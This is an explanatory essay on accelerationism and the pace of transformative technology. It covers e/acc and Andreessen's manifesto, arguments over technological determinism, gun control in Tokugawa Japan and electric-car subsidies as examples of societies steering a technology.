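# Accelerationism and the pacing of transformative technology, in AI and beyond

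## What do accelerationists want, and what do their opponents want?

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological change, or at least not hold it back. Its supporters today are mostly engineers, founders and investors in the technology industry, and they care most about artificial intelligence (AI). They expect faster progress to bring wealth, cures and cheap energy, and they think caution harms people, sometimes fatally, by delaying these benefits. Most of their opponents want powerful AI to arrive later or under tighter conditions, because they think it could do harm that later growth could not make up for. A smaller group wants nobody to build certain systems. Few opponents object to technology in general.

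### Where the word comes from

The idea behind accelerationism is older than the name. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or push its dissolving force further. Citing Nietzsche, they answered, "accelerate the process". In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at Warwick University in England, took up the idea with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a circle that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. Land eventually gave up hope that acceleration would lead to anything better than capitalism. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry feed each other, and nothing works like a thermostat to bring the loop back to a set point. In this account, the loop has no purpose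 beyond its own growth, and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

Benjamin Noys, a critic of this line of thought, gave it the label "accelerationism" in a 2010 book. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the label for the left in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They argued that Land confuses speed with acceleration, because capitalism moves fast but only in a fixed direction. They wanted a movement that could also choose its direction, turning existing technology towards shorter working hours and a planned economy. Land dismissed the project, arguing that whatever reliably feeds acceleration will turn out to be capital, so a left version cannot last. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, instead criticises the manifesto for using "acceleration" to blur together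 speeding up and steering, which are separate things, and observes that its important word is "repurposed". That confusion has outlasted the left movement, and many people who now call for acceleration actually want a change of direction.

Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, found very few remaining accelerationists. But Noys defines the movement by its goal of a future after capitalism, which would exclude the people in Silicon Valley who have since taken over the word. Land has had more success there. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* traces his path from Warwick through the anti-egalitarian "neo-reaction" movement to his current following among technology investors.

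Terrorism analysts also use the word "accelerationists" for far-right extremists who hope to bring about social collapse and then build a white ethnostate. *The No-Human Future*, an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, recounts that Australia's security agency named "accelerationists" among its concerns when it raised the national threat level in August 2024. Technological accelerationists want something quite different, a future of abundance.

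### Effective accelerationism

The modern form dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. E/acc attracted well-known figures including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis. Its founders told followers that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to fear as the main guide to what gets built.

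The founders start from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, they argue that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). They say the universe "favors" life because life does this well and copies itself. They see evolution as a special case of this principle, and intelligence as a faster version of evolution. In their account, companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is the intelligence of the whole system, moving resources to whichever of these organisms uses them best. The founders want to help this process along towards its limit, which they call the technocapital singularity.

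Their trust in markets rests on two further arguments. One borrows a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In the simplest case, where fitness w is just a growth rate, the rule is

d(mean of w)/dt = variance of w.

The founders argue that regulation slows adaptation by making firms more alike. Suppose half of an economy's output comes from firms growing at 2 per cent a year and half from firms growing at 6 per cent. Average growth is 4 per cent, and it rises by about 0.04 of a percentage point in the first year because the faster firms make up a growing share of output. If every firm grows at 4 per cent, selection cannot raise the average. The founders also argue that central control of a chaotic system is "practically impossible", because regulators work with crude models, information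 decays on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads through everything below.

The argument from knowledge is serious, has a long history in economics, and does not depend on the thermodynamics. But it shows only that planners know too little, and leaves open whether a market will avoid harming people outside the transaction. The argument from Fisher's theorem is weaker. "Fitness" there means only the rate at which something spreads, and a firm with an addictive product may be very fit in this sense. Selection also improves a population by removing the failures while the rest survive, but the opponents of speed have in mind a failure that nobody survives, which would leave nothing to select from.

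E/acc also has, in the founders' words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They say that intelligence will have to run on something other than flesh to spread to the stars, and that insisting on the human form is a prejudice like the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They also say nobody need worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious intelligence would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could fill the universe with activity that nobody experiences.

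All of this is supposed to follow the "will of the universe". Even if the physics is right, it only describes what matter tends to do, which is not a reason to help it along. A forest fire turns stored energy into waste heat much faster than the living forest does, but that is no reason to light one. A reader who commented beneath the notes made the same point with a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because nature intends the body's nitrogen and phosphorus for younger organisms. To get from "the universe favours X" to "we should promote X", one needs a further premise that X is good, and physics cannot supply it. At one point the founders include such a premise as a condition, "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Some people may seek that, but someone who cares more about whether the people now alive survive and flourish has been given no reason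 to change their mind. It is also hard to see why an outcome as strongly favoured as the notes suggest would need a movement.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, brought these ideas to a wider audience and dropped most of the physics. He argues that everything good is "downstream of growth", and that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he sees technology as the only lasting source. In his view, markets direct the effort because buyers and sellers have knowledge that planners lack, and most of the gain goes to the public. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. This implies that users would bear most of the loss from delay, but the estimate is an average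 over past technologies and cannot show that the next one is safe.

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning. Land sees humanity as the host of a process that will outgrow it, while Andreessen says the machine "works for us" and that people have always been the masters of technology. They agree about speed but disagree about who ends up in charge, and critics of fast AI development worry about that same question.

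In the manifesto, Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else. He argues that any slowing of AI will therefore cost lives, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also argues that democracies that fall behind in technology will lose to autocratic rivals. His list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the rule that innovators should show that something is safe before releasing it. He blames that principle for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale.

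A columnist in Fortune (2023) replied by asking who was calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. The second question is central, because any count of the lives at stake must include those AI might end. The first understates how a slowdown could affect medicine. Biologists use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a slowdown at the frontier would probably slow some medical work too, even if nobody intended it. The manifesto responds at some length to worries about jobs, wages and the environment, but it offers no argument that the catastrophic risks are small. It only lists existential risk among the "zombie ideas".

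### The range of positions

The best-known demand from the other side came in March 2023, seven months before the manifesto. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and also called for auditing and certification. More than a thousand people signed at first, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. Two months later, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-line warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The New Atlantis calls it odd that technologists should fear their own work so early, and suggests that the large companies may have been courting regulators, though that motive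 would not affect whether the warning is true.

"For" and "against" are too coarse for a debate in which some people want a six-month halt and others a permanent one.

| Position | What its supporters ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Fewer obstacles, and more money, energy and talent | Growth does the most good, and delay kills |
| Leave alone | No push and no brake beyond existing law | Nobody knows enough to set the speed |
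| Steer | Support for protective or useful technologies ahead of dangerous ones | The order of arrival matters more than the speed |
| Pace | A deliberately slower rate of improvement, with development continuing | Safety work and institutions need time to keep up |
| Pause | A temporary halt to some or all development | A particular problem needs solving first |
| Ban | A halt with no set end | Nobody can make the thing safe enough to build |

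The rows overlap. E/acc's founders ask both for acceleration and for the market to be left to adapt by itself, which are different requests whenever a government can offer subsidies. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, a proposal to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies, is a form of steering. The proposals that opened a new round of the AI debate in September 2026 are for pacing. A person can also hold different positions on different technologies. For example, Andreessen's opponents may well want more nuclear power stations.

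### What exactly would be slower, for how long, and at what risk?

Nuclear power also shows why it helps to distinguish invention from adoption. By Andreessen's own account, engineers had the reactor, and in 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand plants by the year 2000, but the country did not build them. Adoption stalled even though the invention was decades old. Even if nobody can stop people from having an idea, we can infer little from that about how fast or how widely a society will use it. The line between invention and adoption is less clear with AI than with reactors, because a company can use a new model to help build the next one before any customer has seen it.

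Permanently refusing a beneficial technology does far more harm than delaying it. If a hypothetical technology would save 100,000 lives a year once in use, a two-year delay that simply moves everything back by two years would result in about 200,000 preventable deaths. Refusal would result in 100,000 every year for as long as the need lasts. The toll of the delay is terrible but finite, and one can weigh it against whatever benefits the two years might bring. Accelerationists often argue against delay with figures that apply to refusal, though they can fairly reply that temporary halts can become permanent.

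The risks also differ in kind. Economic risks are losses measured mainly in money, such as lower wages or a ruined industry. A richer society can compensate people for these, though it often fails to. Later growth does not undo non-economic harms such as mass death, loss of human control over AI or the seizure of power by a small group. The manifesto's best arguments are about wages, prices and employment, so someone could accept all of them and still want frontier AI to advance more slowly.

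### Four claims that accelerationists run together

Accelerationists usually combine separate claims into a single argument, but any of those claims could be true while the others are false.

Some accelerationists believe that what they want to speed up will come anyway. Land believes this about capitalism, e/acc's founders believe it about intelligence, and the AI start-up Mechanize has written an essay defending it for technology in general. Andreessen does not seem to share this view. His manifesto closes with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined", and his complaint about nuclear power makes sense only if societies can turn a technology down.

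Accelerationists argue that delaying a technology kills people. Whether it does depends on what the technology would have done, how long the delay lasts, and how many people a hasty arrival would kill. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology is inevitable. If competition determines when a technology arrives as well as whether it does, a campaign for delay can't kill anyone, because it doesn't delay anything. To hold both claims, an accelerationist has to say that the technology is certain to arrive but the date is not fixed, which concedes to advocates of pacing that a slower pace is possible.

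One argument for haste is that rivals will not wait. This is a claim about particular governments and companies at a particular time, and an agreement between them could make it false. Even where it is true, it supports haste only if the winner gains something by coming first, and a country that builds a system it cannot control may gain very little.

*Steering works better than resisting.* This is the mildest of the four and probably the most popular. The New Atlantis credits e/acc's supporters with wanting more people to make concrete plans for a technology's "development and stewardship". Yet the founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares top-down control of a complex system hopeless, and if that is right, it counts against government attempts to steer a technology as much as attempts to slow it. Anyone who favours steering has to believe that public choices can shape a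 technology to some extent, and then needs a separate argument for why those choices may affect its direction but not its speed.

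## Can a society opt out of a major technology?

A society opts out of a technology when it declines to develop or adopt it, even though others have it or could have it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that nobody has this choice for the most important technologies. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. They defend technological determinism, the claim that physical limits and economic incentives, not human choices, determine which technologies arrive and in what order. The paper compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

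### The case for inevitability

Put as strongly as possible, their argument runs like this:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, often by several people who know nothing of each other's work.
3. Societies that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions, even without any contact.
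4. If a technology gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, and nothing else does the job nearly as well, somebody will build it, and those who refuse will fall behind.
5. AI that fully replaces human workers would give such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them is no substitute.
6. So somebody will build AI that fully replaces human workers, whatever the rest of us decide.

Few people would dispute that technologies depend on earlier ones. As evidence about the speed of invention, Barnett and colleagues cite famous cases of different people inventing the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers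 for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Lemley adds in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Bell had not yet got his telephone to work.

Famous cases show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought it was the normal pattern and collected 261 examples. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) reports much lower rates, which the innovation researcher Matt Clancy drew from several attempts to measure it. By his estimates, about 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and a given invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented within ten years. At a steady 8 per cent per decade, only about a third of inventions would be reinvented within fifty years. These averages probably understate the rate for something like AI. Clancy's *How common is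 independent discovery?* finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be important, and researchers often drop a problem once somebody else has solved it.

Even a very high rate of simultaneous invention would be good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but little evidence about whether a society could decline a technology. The world could have had the telephone without Bell because Gray was also working on it. But both men worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same market, so a society that changed those conditions would have affected both of them.

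The evidence for convergence comes mainly from Mexico. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. The Aztecs nevertheless had irrigation, cities on a street grid, currency, the concept of zero, a hereditary nobility and a tax bureaucracy. But they lacked the steel and gunpowder that the Spanish had, which shows that two societies can develop along the same path and still be centuries apart.

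Barnett and colleagues support their claim about decisive advantage by contrasting nuclear power with nuclear weapons. They argue that a country without reactors can burn coal or gas, or dam a river, for not much more money, so they don't treat the United States' near-abandonment of nuclear power as a counterexample to determinism. No conventional weapon comes close to a nuclear one, and they say this is why many countries built and kept nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit their spread. They conclude that we can learn little from cases where restraint required a small sacrifice about what happens when it requires a large one.

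That is a fair warning about how to read history, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could have built them but rely instead on an ally's promise of protection, so a country may find a political substitute for a technology even when no technical substitute exists.

Barnett and colleagues also describe failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. None of these governments was trying to do without the technology; Britain, for instance, wanted to keep its machines to itself. The episodes show that it is hard to deny a technology to others who want it, because knowledge spreads despite controls. They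 do not show whether everyone who might want a technology could agree to hold back.

### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) answers the essay point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before anyone was born who would be saved and who would be damned. Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users, so both sides of this exchange are describing the future of their own companies.

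Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew the wheel and used it on children's toys, but never for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is not persuaded, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and because the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts.

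The example helps both sides. Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, as the theory of convergence would predict, but then left it almost unused for centuries, which the theory would not predict unless wheels were of little use to them. A determinist can argue that this was the case, since a porter on a steep path may well do better than a man with a barrow. But they have to show this from the terrain and the loads, because the absence of barrows isn't enough to establish it.

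Drago's second example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for it anyway, costs fell as production grew, and it now competes. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already allow for choice in fields with many substitutes, such as energy. But policy partly created this substitute. If people can create a substitute by paying for its development, a determined society may be able to find an alternative to a technology that has none today. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with narrow systems and personal assistants that keep people employable. That is much more speculative than solar power was. Barnett and colleagues have a strong reply in their example of cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a manufacturer can build a thousand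 robots and clean a thousand rooms at once.

AI itself is another of Drago's examples. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, though it would probably have made more money by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose early donors expected no return. Barnett and colleagues note that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model two years later. That is quick, but many of the choices Drago has in mind were made before 2020.

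### What would count against the thesis?

Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could refute the determinists. They can say that any technology a society builds had a decisive advantage, and that any technology it leaves alone had too small an advantage to test their theory.

The charge is fair against some versions of the thesis. Barnett and colleagues begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, regardless of what anyone chooses. Comparisons of isolated societies can test that claim, and the unused wheel and the missing steel count somewhat against it. Later they claim only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Testing this would require measuring the advantage without looking at who adopted the technology. For example, independent experts could name something that engineers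 know how to build, that has no close substitute, and that would give its owner a large military or economic lead within ten years. If nobody had built it thirty years later, and nothing had made it less useful, the thesis would have failed.

Human cloning is the nearest modern candidate for a major technology that societies have opted out of, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like a real counterexample. They answer that cloning would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. The point about advantage is reasonable, since a clone takes some twenty years to grow up. The argument that too little time has passed is more worrying, because a determinist who can always ask for another generation is no longer predicting anything.

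### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up a decisive technology comes from Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told it in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* quotes his thesis that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and went back to a more primitive one. Much of this account is wrong, but the rest is still instructive.

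Portuguese traders are traditionally said to have brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how quickly the weapon spread during Japan's civil wars. By the invasion of Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 per cent of Japanese forces. Tokugawa Ieyasu then defeated his last serious rivals and had to stop them from fighting him again. In 1607 the new government made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder, and required gunsmiths to report to the capital before they sold anything. It later paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they would have no reason to find other customers. It also restricted foreign trade, which cut off the supply of guns from abroad, and made the regional lords keep their wives and heirs in the capital,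 effectively as hostages.

The effect was slow. Output peaked in the middle of the century, with 3,883 guns in 1653, partly because farmers could get gun licences to keep boar and deer off their crops. By about 1700 it had fallen to about 500 a year or fewer. Gun design hardly changed. The Japanese had known of the flintlock, a more modern firing mechanism, since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities.

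The Japanese still kept many guns, perhaps 150,000 to 200,000. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, shows that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, while English-language writers on gun control went on repeating it. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. After the Amakusa rebellion of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and the next lord gave them back. Enomoto attributes the peace to harsh punishment of private violence, to villages that vetted who could hold a gun, and to a tacit understanding that lords and peasants would not shoot at each other. Japan therefore restricted the manufacture, improvement and military use of guns, which is closer to pacing than to a ban.

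*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* recounts that historians also disagree about why gunmaking declined. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman think that peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth thinks that the shoguns deliberately ended production to keep the lords weak. If Lorge and Totman are right, Japan gave up something that hardly anyone wanted, and the case cannot test a thesis about decisive advantages. If Astroth is right, a government withheld a valuable weapon from people who would have bought it. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism provides one piece of evidence for Astroth's view. It describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden workshop that produced weapons until the nineteenth century, so at least one powerful lord still wanted guns enough to defy the shogun. Peace and policy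 probably reinforced each other, since disarmed rivals find it harder to start a war.

The arrangement ended under foreign pressure. By the time Commodore Matthew Perry's American warships arrived in 1853, Western weapons were far ahead of Japan's, the shogunate was short of money, and its gunmaking industry had withered. The shogunate had to let the lords rearm after two centuries of keeping them weak. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that the new weapons and the accompanying army reforms helped speed the regime's collapse in 1868.

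The Tokugawa controls lasted almost 250 years, a long success for a family whose aim was to stay in power, though a determinist can point to how they ended. They worked while one government controlled everyone who might have wanted better guns and no stronger power arrived. Europe had its own backlash against firearms, which Kirkus Reviews notes in a summary of Perrin's book, but it failed on a continent of warring states. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad find that governments generally adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. So the pressure to adopt is real but varies with the amount of competition, which people can sometimes change. The Tokugawa case also shows the risk of slowing down alone, because Japan's gap with the outside world kept growing and was widest when the outsiders arrived.

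### Four meanings of "you cannot opt out"

People who say that nobody can opt out may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

People who say that a major technology can't be refused may mean that no individual can refuse it. Individuals can avoid using most technologies. The Amish do without many of them and are still here, as a self-described technodeterminist points out in *Water Above the Ocean*, an undated reply to Mechanize. But individuals often can't avoid the consequences. Someone who never drives still lives in a city that planners laid out for cars, and someone who never uses an AI model may still lose a job to one. Since individuals can't protect themselves by abstaining, there is a reason to make the decision collectively.

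Barnett and colleagues may mean that no country can opt out of advanced AI, since they say that a nation without it would quickly fall far behind. That may well be right, and falling behind could be intolerable for a country with armed rivals, though that depends on how large the advantage is, how close the rivals are and whether allies will help. Whether a slowdown could survive competition between the United States and China depends on the same factors.

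The pressure on each country to adopt a technology does not prove that the world cannot opt out. At a concert where everyone is standing, nobody can sit down and still see the stage, but if everyone sat, they would all see just as well. Similarly, countries are forced to adopt a technology only because some other country has it or soon might, so none would fall behind if none built it. The world may still fail to hold back, because governments don't trust each other, cannot detect cheating, or want the benefits for their own sake. Those obstacles are serious, but they are different from the advantage a rival gains by going first, and their size varies from one technology to another.

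The last possible meaning is that nobody can opt out for ever. Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) quotes a version from 2017 by Sam Altman of OpenAI: "scientific advancement eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it." There is a simple argument for this. Suppose that in any year there is a probability *p* that somebody breaks a worldwide ban. The probability that the ban survives *n* years is

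(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as the years pass, however small *p* is. If *p* stays constant, the technology is certain to arrive eventually. (If *p* falls fast enough over time, for example because people lose interest or find something better, the ban has some chance of lasting for good.)

If a ban has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, it has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. The technology is equally inevitable in both cases, but its arrival date is not fixed, and most people now alive would care very much about the difference.

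The form a change takes also remains open. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* argues that household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago, not because electricity was bound to win. *Water Above the Ocean* uses the example of the British Empire. Britain was going to lose it sooner or later, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. In *human agency at stake*, LessWrong user senyakk accepts that full automation is coming but insists that people can choose where and how fast to deploy it, and who benefits.

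Advocates of pacing therefore do not have to refute determinism. They want a slower arrival, and Barnett and colleagues grant that even for a transformative technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." Their case against delay is a separate argument, made in two short paragraphs, that full automation ought to come soon because it would bring abundance and medical cures. If pacing is a mistake, it is because the benefits of haste outweigh the dangers or because a particular plan would not work, and neither follows from determinism.

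### Does inevitability excuse those who hasten it?

If it matters when a technology arrives and what form it takes, then whoever brings it forward is responsible for the difference they make, even if it would have arrived anyway. Similarly, in a murder trial, no court would accept the defence that the victim would have died eventually, because the killer changed when and how the victim died.

The excuse works better for someone whose refusal would make no difference. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company and an equally good candidate takes it the next morning, the refusal has changed almost nothing. Some people would still refuse because they believe one should not take part in a wrong even if others will commit it. Drago holds that people remain responsible for what they do under incentives, and compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". But in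 frontier AI the replacement is often not as good. Drago mentions reports that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars and then raised the offer, which would make little sense if the researcher were easy to replace.

Mechanize's founders cannot easily claim that their work makes no difference, because they say they want to speed up automation. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that they want a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If their work has no effect on when automation arrives, those engineers would be wasting their time. If it does have an effect, the founders deserve credit for the resulting good and blame for the harm. They may be right that the good is greater and so need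 no excuse, but if they are wrong, inevitability does not excuse them.

If full automation is inevitable, a company that brings it forward by six months is responsible only for those six months. That may still be a serious responsibility, because governments would have six months less to prepare. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level within twenty years. Mechanize expects redistribution, investments and charity to support people who can no longer earn a living, but governments would have less time to arrange this. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author expects AI to save many lives and does not want America to stop alone, asks Mechanize's founders to defend that loss of time openly instead of posing as "innocent agents of gravity".

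## What does the switch to electric cars show about guiding a technology instead of resisting it?

Electric cars are a good test of the claim that steering a technology works better than resisting it, because governments have tried both within the past few years and the sales records are detailed. People bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets. That count includes plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery that charges from the mains. Only about 5 per cent of cars on the road were electric, because cars last a long time.

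Electric cars made up 24 per cent of new car sales in the first half of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). The agency expects 29 per cent for the full year, partly because conflict in the Middle East has raised oil prices.

### How early support makes a technology cheap

A new product is often expensive because few people buy it, and the high price keeps sales low. Governments can break this cycle by paying part of the price or requiring companies to sell the product. As output grows, factories get bigger, workers find faster methods, engineers reduce waste and suppliers start making specialised parts. Costs fall, more people buy without help, and the government can gradually withdraw its support. A company has little reason to pay for this process alone, because competitors will copy much of what it learns.

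Economists describe the result with a learning curve, which relates cost to cumulative output, meaning everything an industry has ever made:

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b).

C₀ is the cost when cumulative output is x₀, and b measures how steeply cost falls as output grows. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, b is about 0.32. After five doublings, cumulative output is 32 times its starting level, and cost is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of its starting level. A battery that cost $1,000 would then cost about $330.

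An industry that has made 1 million units doubles its cumulative output by making another 1 million, but its fifth doubling takes another 16 million. A subsidy of a fixed amount per unit therefore buys far more cost reduction early on than later.

Actual battery prices have fallen further than in this example. McKerracher, who heads transport research at the consultancy BloombergNEF, puts the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest price is still 92 per cent below the 2010 level after inflation. If prices fell 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, a fall of that size would take between eleven and twelve doublings, or roughly a 3,000-fold increase in output.

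Not all of this is due to support for electric cars. Sony put the first lithium-ion cells on sale in 1991, and Korean battery makers grew alongside the smartphone market, so buyers of electronics paid for some of the early learning about how to make batteries. Cheaper batteries also lead to more electric car sales, so causation runs both ways. And prices can fall even when production costs don't. The IEA notes that many of the companies making cathode material, the most expensive ingredient in a battery cell, have been losing money since 2023. Manufacturers have also switched to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which were more than 40 per cent cheaper in 2025 than the main alternative.

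Battery prices rose in 2026 for only the second time since BloombergNEF began its annual survey in 2010. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise mainly to trade disruption and to heavy demand for batteries that store power for electricity grids and data centres. Prices for electric vehicle packs rose by only 2 per cent, and BloombergNEF expects the long decline to resume, though more slowly.

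Government support has shrunk relative to the market, as the theory predicts. Governments paid for more than 12 per cent of all spending on electric cars in 2019 and just under 7 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. Their support still totalled about $60 billion in 2025, or nearly $3,000 a car, because sales had grown so much. China accounted for nearly 60 per cent of that, although many electric cars no longer need help to compete there. Nearly 70 per cent of the battery electric cars sold in China in 2025 were cheaper than their petrol equivalents before any government incentive. China began taxing lithium-ion batteries at 2 per cent in September 2026 and will double the rate a year later, 陆 (2026) reports in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

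### Four policies side by side

| Place | Main instruments | Turning points | Electric share of new cars, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Exemption from a 10% purchase tax, trade-in grants, credit quotas for carmakers | Quotas from 2019; trade-in grants from April 2024; tax exemption halved in January 2026 | Almost 55% |
| Norway | Exemption from value-added tax (VAT) and most of the registration tax | Tax relief from 1990; target of only zero-emission sales by 2025; relief to end in 2028 | About 97% |
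| European Union | Limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each carmaker's new cars | Tighter limit in 2025; target of zero in 2035, which the European Commission proposed to soften in December 2025 | Just under 27% |
| United States | Tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers, with fuel-economy and emissions rules for carmakers | Credit ended on 30 September 2025 | About 10%, but 6–7% in the last quarter |

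China regulated carmakers and subsidised buyers at the same time. Under its credit system, a carmaker earns credits by producing electric cars, and one that falls short of its quota has to buy credits from a competitor. The trade-in scheme gave buyers 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) for replacing an old car with an electric one and 15,000 yuan for replacing it with a conventional one. When several cities suspended the scheme in July 2025, national electric sales fell by 10 per cent in a month, so many buyers were still responding to the grant, even in the world's most competitive market. Some dealers abused the scheme by registering new cars as sold and then reselling them as used, and the IEA cites estimates that these made up roughly 4 per cent of electric sales.

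Norway relied mainly on taxes. It taxes new conventional cars heavily, based on weight and emissions, so exempting electric cars gives them a large price advantage. Norway was also an easy case because it was rich, had abundant hydroelectric power, and had no car industry to protect. Even there, only a little more than a third of the cars on the road are electric, because people replace old cars slowly.

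The EU gives the clearest evidence that deadlines matter. Its CO₂ limits did not tighten between 2021 and 2024, and electric sales in Europe roughly stagnated from 2022. In 2025 the limit dropped to 15 per cent below the 2021 level. Carmakers brought out cheaper models to comply, and electric sales rose by more than 30 per cent. By then the EU had allowed carmakers to meet the limit on average over 2025 to 2027, so even a softened deadline had a large effect. New subsidies in Italy and Poland and tax breaks for company cars in Germany also contributed to the rise.

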